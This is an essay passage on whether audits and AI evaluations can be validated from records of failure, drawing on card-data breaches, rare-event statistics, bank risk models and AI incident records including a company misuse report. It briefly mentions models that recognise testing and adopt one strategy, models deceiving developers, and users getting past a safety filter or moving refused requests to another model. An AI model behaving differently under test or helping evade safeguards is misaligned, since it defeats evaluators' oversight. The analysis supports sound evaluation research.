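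After a breach, a forensic investigator examines the firm. Visa's (2010) template for the investigator's report included a section on compliance status. The investigator already knows that the defences failed and roughly where, and can look for an unmet requirement among more than two hundred. Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant companies, along with RBS WorldPay, another processor that attackers had robbed within months of a clean Trustwave audit. Visa restored Heartland in May 2009 after a different assessor passed it, and said that the company had dealt with "previous deficiencies".

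The pseudonymous blogger security curmudgeon (2009), in *PCI: A Brand, Not a Security Standard*, argued from that phrase that if the deficiencies existed in April 2008, either the standard did not cover them or the assessor missed them. The blogger left out a third possibility, that Heartland let its controls lapse after the audit. These explanations call for different remedies: a better standard, better assessors or more frequent checks. Visa's claim does not distinguish between them, because it treats every breach as a failure by the merchant. *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), a post on DataBreaches.net, describes how its author asked the council whether a firm could ever count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data, and more than a month later had received only an automatic reply.

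If investigators withdraw compliance after every breach, no breach can count against the standard. Majka made a narrower, testable claim that gaps in the required controls had been "major contributors" to every breach Visa reviewed. To check it, an outsider would need to know which control failed in each case, whether the last audit had passed that control, and how the failure let the thieves in, but the card companies did not publish these details. A lapse after the audit is an especially weak explanation for the Hannaford breach, since the malware was already running when the certificate arrived. According to a Massachusetts state report quoted in SC Magazine, up-to-date malware protection was unlikely to have stopped the breach, but encryption would have.

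The same defence is possible under the European code of practice, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation. If a model later does something its evaluators had thought impossible, the Commission or the developer's rivals could say that the elicitation had not been state of the art. That might well be true. But if they said it every time, the developer would take the blame and no failure would ever count against the evaluation method.

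### Controls that lapse between audits

The card companies were right that many firms do not stay compliant. Verizon carries out interim assessments of client firms some months before their final annual audit and publishes the results. Nearly all of these firms had passed a previous audit, yet 92.5% failed the interim assessment in Verizon's 2013 report, 88.9% in its 2014 report and 80% in its 2015 report. The table gives later figures from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*.

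| Year of assessment | Firms with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The trend is less reliable than the general level. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) attributes the jump in 2020 largely to a change in the sample. The share of data from the Asia-Pacific region, where 85% of firms were fully compliant, rose from 9.3% to 23%. Verizon links the fall in 2023 partly to preparation for a new version of the standard. The samples also seem to have become very small. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 34 firms in 2022 and 63 in 2023, with nine of the 63 fully compliant.

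An interim check also cannot show how many of the missing controls had lapsed, because some may never have worked and the previous assessor may have passed them by mistake.

These figures help in judging the industry's claim. Suppose that breaches were unrelated to compliance, so that breached firms were a random draw from firms that had once passed. If a share p of such firms is fully compliant on an ordinary day, the chance that investigators find no compliant firm among ten breached ones is (1 − p)^10. If p is 11.1%, the figure in Verizon's 2014 report, that chance is 31%, and ten breaches without a compliant victim would be almost no evidence about whether the standard works. If p is 55.4%, as in 2016, the chance falls to about 0.03%, and the same record would be strong evidence that compliance protects firms.

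The second result depends on investigators being no stricter after a breach than Verizon is at an interim check, which is doubtful. Verizon's comparisons of individual requirements are more useful than a single verdict. In 2017 Verizon reported that the breached firms it had investigated did worse than its other clients on 10 of the 12 requirements. A year later, according to eWeek, it found that only 8.4% of breached organisations met the requirement for logging and monitoring, whereas 60.3% of its clients met it in the interim checks of 2023. Poor monitoring very plausibly lets thieves stay longer, but an investigator who learns that intruders went unnoticed for months is also likely to conclude that the monitoring was inadequate, so the breach itself affects the score.

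A fairer test would judge a firm's compliance before anyone knew whether it would be breached. Dark Reading (2009) asked how many certified firms would do well if they were scanned at random times instead of on a schedule. Unannounced checks on a random sample of certified firms, as strict as a forensic investigation, would show how common compliance gaps are at firms that have not been breached.

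### Why counting breaches does not give an error rate

Measuring how often the audit gives a false pass requires knowing how many certified firms were insecure. Breaches are a poor guide to this, partly because not all of them are known. Target and Hannaford both learned of their thefts from outsiders, and firms with weak security are presumably the least likely to notice a theft themselves.

The number of certified firms that were not breached is also missing. The Star Tribune could not determine how many of Trustwave's clients had suffered breaches soon after passing their audits, because Visa and MasterCard keep the lists of merchants and their assessors secret. The newspaper identified Target and at least six others, but Trustwave had done thousands of audits, so this could be a terrible record or a normal one for the largest firm in the business.

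Even a full list of breaches would mislead without a comparison of breach rates at certified and uncertified merchants. Majka testified that about 90% of large US merchants had validated their compliance. Suppose certification halves a merchant's annual risk of a breach, from 2% to 1%. Among 1,000 large merchants, the 900 certified ones would suffer nine breaches a year and the other 100 would suffer two. Certified merchants would account for 82% of the breaches even though the audit worked well.

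Attackers also prefer firms with more to steal, and those firms spend more on security, which can make security look harmful. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, built a causal model to show how simple statistical comparisons produce such spurious results. They could not determine which security measures reduce harm with the evidence then available.

### What better studies found

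In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found that firms with more precautions had more incidents in the raw data from an official survey of Israeli businesses. This was partly because many firms buy security after an attack. The survey went to 2,500 firms in 2020–2021, and 81% replied.

To deal with this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many precautions a firm takes but does not otherwise affect whether it suffers an incident. Their variable was whether a firm had fully implemented a government security directive issued in June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. This limited the analysis to the 993 firms that knew of the directive. The 384 that had fully implemented it averaged 15.8 of the survey's 20 precautions, and 42% of them had dealt with an incident in the past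 year. The others averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had dealt with one. If the directive worked only through the number of precautions, then 1.1 extra precautions cut the share of firms with an incident by seven percentage points, or about six points per precaution.

The full analysis also adjusts for firm size, industry and internet use. It estimates that, for the firms at greatest risk, adopting six basic precautions cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six include prompt updates, two-factor authentication and a strong password policy. An earlier version of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), argues that the true effect is probably larger, because firms that invest little in security may not notice attacks.

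There are two reasons for caution. An "incident" includes attempts that the firm stopped, and only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident reported any harm. The instrument is also open to question. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, but a vigilant firm may also train its staff better and react faster. If so, the estimated effect of the precautions includes the effects of better training and faster reactions.

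Insurance records solve a different part of the problem because they cover every customer, including those that never make a claim, and a claim means that somebody lost money. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) drew on several insurers' studies in a review of 18 papers that together tested 128 variables. They found that the most effective measure was reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by closing unused connections, followed by installing security updates quickly. Customers of the insurer Coalition that ran software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim.

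The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, are harder to reconcile. A Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Yet when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. Marsh did not adjust for differences between firms, so large and heavily targeted companies may have distorted the results. Woods and Seymour suggest that a control also loses much of its effect when a company applies it inconsistently. They conclude that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk.

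That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which is almost all correlational and favours controls that researchers can see from outside a network. But it identifies a weakness in any checklist audit, because a firm can have monitoring software and ignore its alerts, as Target did.

These studies all concern controls, so they do not show what a certificate adds. The nearest evidence is about a different standard, ISO/IEC 27001, for which Gandal and colleagues cite mixed results on the technical security of Norwegian electricity-grid operators.

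### How far breaches changed the standard

The council had a two-year cycle for revising the standard, and Russo told Congress that it also looked for the root causes of breaches and could act quickly if it found a gap. The dates don't make clear how much individual breaches influenced the revisions. Version 3.0 came out in November 2013, the month the attackers entered Target's network, so it cannot have been a response to that theft. Version 3.2, in April 2016, added requirements for multi-factor authentication and closer scrutiny of service providers. Both additions match weaknesses at Target, but other companies had the same weaknesses.

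Version 4.0 was the largest revision since 2004, with 64 new requirements, according to Verizon (2023). It replaced the previous version at the end of March 2024, and firms had another year to meet the new requirements in full. Version 4.0.1, which clarified it, has been the only active version since the start of 2025. One important addition requires merchants to list and authorise the small programs that outside companies supply for online payment pages, because thieves increasingly tamper with these programs to copy card numbers as customers type them. The new version also puts more emphasis on whether a control achieves its purpose. Verizon says that under the previous version many firms installed controls and then forgot about them.

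After all these revisions, the standard still has the weakness that experts suspected at Heartland. Verizon's 2024 report describes the encryption requirement as covering card numbers sent over "open, public networks". The council may have good reasons not to require encryption on private lines, since other controls are supposed to keep intruders off them, but it did not add the requirement even after thieves stole 130 million cards.

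Loss figures were more useful for judging a rival approach, Britain's replacement of magnetic stripes with chip cards, which are much harder to copy. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the 2009 hearing, cited industry figures showing that losses on card transactions in Britain fell by 67% between 2004 and 2007, from £219 million to £73 million. The same figures showed that counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46% between 2006 and 2007, as criminals used copied cards in countries without chips. Britain had annual totals from before the change, so people could see both the benefit and the shift of fraud abroad, but nobody had such a series for audited and unaudited merchants.

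The breaches therefore discredited the belief that a certificate means a firm is secure, and they exposed some very poor audits. They did not show that the required controls are useless, and the Israeli results suggest that the basic ones help a good deal. By 2014 the council's spokesman was telling the Star Tribune that "compliance does not equal security". This defended the standard against its critics, but it also gave up the prediction that a certified firm would be secure, which had made the audit useful to anyone who relied on it. The card companies still require the audit, and no one has published an estimate of how often it passes a firm that thieves could easily breach. Planting faults could provide an estimate without waiting for a theft, as researchers showed when they tested PCI scanners on a deliberately insecure website.

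## What years without a catastrophe can and cannot prove

Bank supervisors could count exceptions, and card companies could count thefts, but none of the catastrophes that mandated AI evaluations chiefly concern has been recorded so far. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the evaluations work, as a short calculation shows.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials, and that it never happens. The obvious estimate of p is zero, but many larger values would often have produced the same clean record. The chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, because any larger value would make the clean record a surprise:

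(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if none of 1,500 patients has a serious reaction to a drug, its maker can be 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 500 would have one. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion of how to interpret a count of zero.

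For AI, a convenient trial is the model-year, or one model in general use for one year. It takes about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe to bound the yearly risk per model below 1 in 1,000. With 30 advanced models in use at any time, that would take a century. The standard is not very strict, since 30 models at that level of risk would cause a catastrophe about every 33 years.

A regulator might settle for less and ask only whether a quiet period favours a good test over a bad one. Suppose that models which pass the good test have a yearly risk of 0.1%, and models which pass the bad one have a yearly risk of 1%. After one model has been in use for five quiet years, the likelihood ratio is

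0.999^5 / 0.99^5 = 0.995 / 0.951 ≈ 1.05.

The record without a catastrophe is only 1.05 times as likely under the good test as under the bad one. A regulator who started undecided would be 51% confident that the test was the good one. The ratio would reach 20 only after about 330 model-years without a catastrophe. One catastrophe would divide the ratio by about ten, cancelling out some 250 of those model-years. By comparison, a bank that checks its value-at-risk daily gets 250 trials a year.

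### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

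The two NASA researchers also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and combine their outputs by vote, assuming the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

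Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute a model of ultra-reliable software but can never confirm one. Similarly, a catastrophe soon after an AI system passed an evaluation would be strong evidence against the evaluation, but we could not feasibly wait long enough without one to get strong evidence for it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the point in Bayesian terms, treating probability as an observer's degree of belief. If an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

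t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half, so five years without a catastrophe support only an even chance of five more. The formula assumes no prior knowledge of the system. Most people have some, but any confidence beyond even odds must come from that knowledge rather than from the record.

Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation authorities did not set a numerical failure rate for software, because no available method could verify one, and relied on good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, a safety case could not assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the test results. Plant designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. An AI regulator could similarly limit how much passing an evaluation counts towards the case for release. Developers would then have to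 rely partly on safeguards that work even if the evaluation is wrong.

Self-driving cars are a more hopeful case. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far they would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to test the injury rate.

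Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly covered the distance. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its injury figures are already convincing. Over the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo counted 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three instead of 50. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

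Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Even a record with no deaths over 270 million miles would barely show that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Injury rates could be compared much earlier, and it is reasonable to expect death rates to follow the same pattern, because similar mistakes cause minor and fatal crashes. To use this method, AI evaluations would need a less serious harm that happens often and has the same causes as the catastrophe, and it is hard to name one for biological weapons.

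### Testing faster than real life

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be given them quickly in a test. A tester can then fit centuries of use into a short trial. This doesn't help with flight software that already handles ten inputs a second. But if a system normally handles one input a day, testing it at ten inputs a second would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million.

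Testers can check some AI safeguards thousands of times in an afternoon by sending a model dangerous requests. If the model refuses 3,000 in a row, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests gets through. But attackers can send thousands of requests too, and at a rate just under that bound, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes on average. Littlewood and Strigini also stress that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, which is a hard requirement to meet here because attackers look for requests that the testers did not think of.

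*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the limit as a theorem. For any fixed rule about what counts as a harmful response and any maximum number of trials the evaluator can run, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is uninformative. Varying the prompts does not remove the limit. A stricter scoring rule may help, because counting borderline answers as harmful makes the event more common and so easier to measure. However, if a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one strategy throughout, combining several kinds of test adds less than it seems to, because that strategy affects every result.

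### New models and heavy tails

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same from one trial to the next. Aircraft of one design can fly for decades, but AI developers usually replace their leading models within months, so reaching 3,000 model-years would require pooling the records of many different models.

Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of pooling for software. Suppose that a development method has produced n products, all of them safe enough, and that nothing else is known about it. The probability that the next product will also be safe enough is then

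(n + 1) / (n + 2),

which is 92% after ten successes. They thought even this was probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. For AI, the assumption fails where it matters most. Developers build each new model to do things that its predecessors could not, and those new abilities are what might make it dangerous.

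Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.01% for the first generation of models and grows tenfold with each new generation, and each generation is in use for a year. The chance of getting through the first three years without a catastrophe is 98.9%, but the risk in the fourth year is 10%. Someone who pooled the data from the first three years would learn almost nothing about the risk in the fourth.

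Even a record that includes some accidents can badly understate the danger if loss sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the total. Suppose that misuse of a model costs $1 million in an ordinary year and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand. The expected loss is about $11 million a year, but 99.5% of five-year records will show an average of $1 million. Nobody knows whether AI losses follow this pattern. It seems plausible for harms that spread by themselves, such as an epidemic or a computer worm, and California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum size but no maximum.

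### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

Developers add safeguards to models that a test flags as dangerous, so when a flagged model causes no catastrophe, we can rarely tell whether the safeguards worked or the warning was wrong. A catastrophe caused by a model that passed would be evidence that the test missed a danger.

Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. Each dangerous model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and safeguards remove 95% of that risk if a test flags the model. A good test flags 20 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. A worthless test flags 20 at random and catches two of the dangerous ones, the expected number. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 97.6% with the good test and 92.2% with the worthless one. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a test is better than chance.

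The warnings are even harder to judge. Of the good test's 20 flags, 12 are false alarms. But in 99.6% of years, none of the 20 flagged models will cause a catastrophe, because the safeguards work. Anyone who scored the test by outcomes in those years would count all 20 flags as false alarms. The developer pays for the safeguards every year and never sees the disasters they prevent. That creates pressure to raise the threshold, and past outcomes provide no evidence against raising it.

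Lenders have a milder version of this problem. They don't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but they can find out by lending to a random sample of the people they would normally reject and accepting a few bad debts. Nobody could responsibly release a random sample of dangerous models without safeguards, so evidence about the warnings has to come from controlled trials or from attempts that safeguards blocked, much as engineers estimate accident rates from precursors.

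### Loans that never default

Bank regulators have long required banks to quantify risks with little or no loss history. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank that used its own credit ratings to set capital had to estimate each borrower's probability of default. Some portfolios, such as loans to governments and other banks, had gone years without a default, but an estimate of zero would have been unreasonable.

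Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the upper bound as the estimate. They imagined 800 borrowers in three grades: 100 in grade A, the safest, 400 in B and 300 in C. None had defaulted. The method assumes only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly. Grade A can then be no riskier than the other two, so its most cautious estimate treats all 800 borrowers as equally risky:

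p_A ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/800) = 0.37%.

The bound for grade B can use the records of both B and C, which gives 0.43%. No grade is riskier than C, so its bound can use only the records of its own 300 borrowers and is 0.99%.

These figures assume that borrowers default independently, but a recession can make many default at once. Pluto and Tasche recalculated with the lowest correlation that Basel II used for companies, 12%, and the bound for grade A rose from 0.37% to 1.31%. A year without defaults is weaker evidence when defaults are correlated, because all 800 borrowers may have survived thanks to a good year for the economy. Failures of AI models are probably correlated too, since one new way of getting round safeguards may work on several models. If so, even 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence than the rule of three implies.

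The method also requires choosing a confidence level, which the data cannot settle. For grade A, with independent defaults, the bound is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche argued for moderate levels but left the decision partly to expert judgement. They also saw little use for their bounds in backtesting, because experts' estimates would normally be well below them. For example, a bound of 1% cannot show that an expert's estimate of 0.1% is wrong.

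*Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes the method as widely used. It is a good precedent for putting the burden of scarce data on firms, since a bank with little data has to use a higher estimate of default risk and hold more capital until it has more. An AI regulator could similarly require stronger safeguards for models with little history.

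The numbers would not carry over to AI models. The newest model is like grade C in that, if it is the most dangerous yet, the records of older models cannot bound its risk. After it has been in use for one year without a catastrophe, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95% on its yearly risk. A loan book, by contrast, has hundreds of borrowers, and the bank can lose no more on each than it lent.

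### The loss expected once in a thousand years

Basel II also covered operational risk, which includes fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Under its advanced measurement approach, a bank could use its own model to estimate the yearly loss that it would exceed in only about one year in a thousand. Banks had to base the estimate on at least five years of their own losses, or three when they first adopted the approach. They supplemented these with losses at other banks, experts' scenarios of large disasters, and judgements about their own controls.

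Suppose a bank has 20 losses a year above $1 million, so that it has 100 of them after five years. Suppose also that the chance of a loss exceeding x million dollars is x^(−a), a common heavy-tailed form in which a smaller a means a heavier tail. Over 1,000 years the bank would have 20,000 losses. The size that only one in 20,000 exceeds is

x = 20,000^(1/a).

If the bank's data give an estimate of 1.5 for a, the answer is $737 million. But with 100 losses, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.15, so the data are also compatible with values from roughly 1.2 to 1.8. The answer is $3.8 billion at 1.2 and about $245 million at 1.8, and the bank could justifiably report any figure in that range. The calculation also assumes that losses too large to appear in the data follow the same curve as the recorded ones.

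Pooling loss data gave banks more large losses to work with, but someone had to decide whether a fraud at one bank could happen at another with different controls. Scenarios covered events that nobody had suffered, but they relied on the judgement of people whose employer would benefit from a low estimate.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the approach, and it did so in its final reforms of December 2017. It objected to the models' complexity and to the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare. The replacement is a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and business volume. It can also include average losses over ten years, though national authorities may leave them out.

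Here regulators abandoned a method because models disagreed, without waiting for the losses it was supposed to predict. AI regulators could use the same check by asking several teams to evaluate one model separately. If their answers differ widely, some of them must be wrong. Agreement would be less informative, since the teams might share a mistaken assumption. The Committee also took 13 years to act, and it had a simple formula to fall back on, whereas no comparable formula exists for how dangerous an AI model is.

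### What prior knowledge adds

The best reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher whose group had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem objected to treating a self-driving car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Nobody would develop such a car without extensive precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

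Conservative Bayesian methods try to answer this without asking for more prior knowledge than an assessor can defend. The assessor states one limited belief, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model's yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to be 95% sure that it is no more than 1 in 1,000. The worst case consistent with the first belief is a 90% chance that the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. After n quiet model-years, the assessor's confidence is at least

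0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

This reaches 95% after about 830 model-years, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. That reduction would matter for cars or medical devices that operate in large numbers. After five model-years, however, confidence has risen only from 90% to 90.04%. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which an observer can run only 1,000 hours of tests. To conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours, the observer must essentially believe this before the tests begin. The mailing-list post also acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

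For AI, the source of the 90% therefore matters a great deal. With weak models, it can come from common sense, because a model that cannot write a working program will not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. With the most capable models, much of it comes from the capability evaluations. A developer that uses a passing result to justify its prior confidence cannot cite later years without a catastrophe as independent support for the test, since nearly all the confidence was there at the start. Other grounds for confidence, such as the difficulty of obtaining a dangerous pathogen, avoid this circularity, but they are reasons to think a catastrophe is unlikely whether or not the test works.

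## Records of harm from AI systems in use

Although no AI catastrophe is on record, journalists, developers and courts regularly record lesser harms. If these records were good enough, they might be used to correct evaluations, as trading losses were used to correct value-at-risk models. But most of the people who keep them do so for other purposes, and how a case gets into a record affects what anyone can learn from it.

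### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from AI in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and the database's incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. *AI Incident Roundup*, by the database's editor (Atherton, 2026), sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July into ten groups, none of which is for biological or chemical weapons. The incidents include 27 cases of scams and impersonation, 25 of political influence, 19 of invented citations and similar errors in formal documents, 18 involving robotaxis and other machines, and 11 in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, violence or delusions.

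Atherton warns readers not to treat these counts as frequencies. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because he noticed election deepfakes there and then searched back through the local press. Other entries concern old events, such as an earthquake alert system's failure to warn millions of people in February 2023.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger and less selective. Software finds events in the news, and an AI system labels each one an incident if harm occurred or a hazard if harm plausibly could occur. The monitor had about 18,935 entries in mid-November. Its hazards include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The labels can also be inconsistent. One entry's summary describes significant financial fraud by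 hackers using AI in Hyderabad, but the event is labelled a hazard, with the explanation that no harm has occurred.

### Lawsuits and official reports

Americans filed more than 700 lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Few of them bear on dangerous capabilities. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that 11.9% of the cases were patent claims, 11.2% were copyright claims and 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, which here means violations of privacy and misuse of personal data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 was the largest copyright settlement in history (Tufts Now, *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims*, 2026), but capability evaluations were not meant to predict it.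 *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI hardly appear.

Allegations of harm to users are closer to what evaluators test. Atherton's list includes claims that ChatGPT reinforced a Californian man's delusions before a suicide attempt, and that it helped plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. An allegation does not establish that the chatbot caused the harm, but if a case goes to trial, the court may obtain the full chat logs and hear experts on causation, which would give much better evidence than a news story.

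Official reports could eventually be the best source. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and California has required reports of "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Outsiders can learn little from either so far, because the EU act does not oblige the Office to publish what it receives and California exempts the reports from its public-records law. California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. The state's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths and injuries, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, so it excludes ordinary fraud and data theft.

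In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026

AI companies can see misuse that the press never reports, because it passes through their own servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which a rival secretly trains a model on the answers of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

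Some of these operations did serious damage. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 Claude personas posed as real people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles and test-fired one rocket, apparently without success.

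The five biology cases are the best for comparing an evaluation with later use, because Anthropic discusses its earlier tests alongside them. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

| Research | Claude models named | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity better | None | Helped edit research papers, after a safety filter had blocked earlier requests |
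| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Helped with study design, data analysis and editing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules as possible painkillers and other drugs | None | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesigning toxins | None | Helped with the design work and wrote progress reports |

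None of the five cases can be properly matched to an earlier evaluation result for the same model. Anthropic says evaluations put Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it names neither model in the cases. It gives no evaluation scores for the three models it does name.

The bird flu case comes closest to a comparison between a predicted capability and an outcome. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had provided mainly clerical help, which fitted its view that neither model could do expert-level biology. However, Anthropic made both judgements itself, and the research was at too early a stage to have an outcome. The grant application is evidence that Opus 5 is useful to a virologist, but it does not show whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

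The conventional-weapons cases were more useful to evaluators because they apparently helped extend the list of dangers that Anthropic tests for. The company found people using Claude to develop software for missiles, drones and air-defence suppression, and alongside the report it introduced new evaluations of weapons development and of finding targets from fragmentary information. Barnett and Thiergart had worried that evaluators would overlook whole routes to harm. Monitoring real use is one way to find some of those routes, but here it did not show whether any existing score was right.

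### Why a harm may be missing

Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it involved distillation. The lack of other cases may not be reassuring, because a harm can be missing from a record for any of four reasons.

1. It did not happen. The model may be incapable of it, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried.
2. Nobody noticed it. The people behind the chikungunya platform began sending requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, where Anthropic could not see them. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.
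3. People noticed the harm but did not trace it to AI. Americans lost $2.95 billion to impersonation scams in 2024, a figure that Alan Gray's *AI as an Emerging Tort Risk* cites while pointing out that it is not limited to scams that used AI. Attribution could be harder still for a disease. Chikungunya circulates naturally, so investigators might mistake a deliberate release for an ordinary outbreak.
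4. It would have happened without AI. The event itself may be on record, but the extra harm that an evaluation tries to anticipate is absent. Criminals were already stealing and reselling data before they had AI agents, and an experienced gang might have robbed many of the same victims anyway.

Only the first reason can support a test result that cleared the model, and only if people tried to misuse the model and failed because it was incapable. The other reasons can make a count too high or too low. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with a model's help. Investigators notice half of them and trace a fifth of those to the model, so the record contains ten. If 70 of the 100 attacks would have happened anyway, the model added 30 attacks, three times the recorded number. If 98 would have happened anyway, it added two, a fifth of the recorded number.

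### Counts without a measure of use

As with card breaches, even a complete list of harms would not give a rate without a measure of how much people used AI. Atherton had counted 108 new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and the 148 added between May and July were 37% more. If use also grew by 37%, the rate of harm did not change, and if use doubled, the rate fell by 31%. The editors' research in Kosovo and elsewhere also raised the count, but it did not change how often harm occurred.

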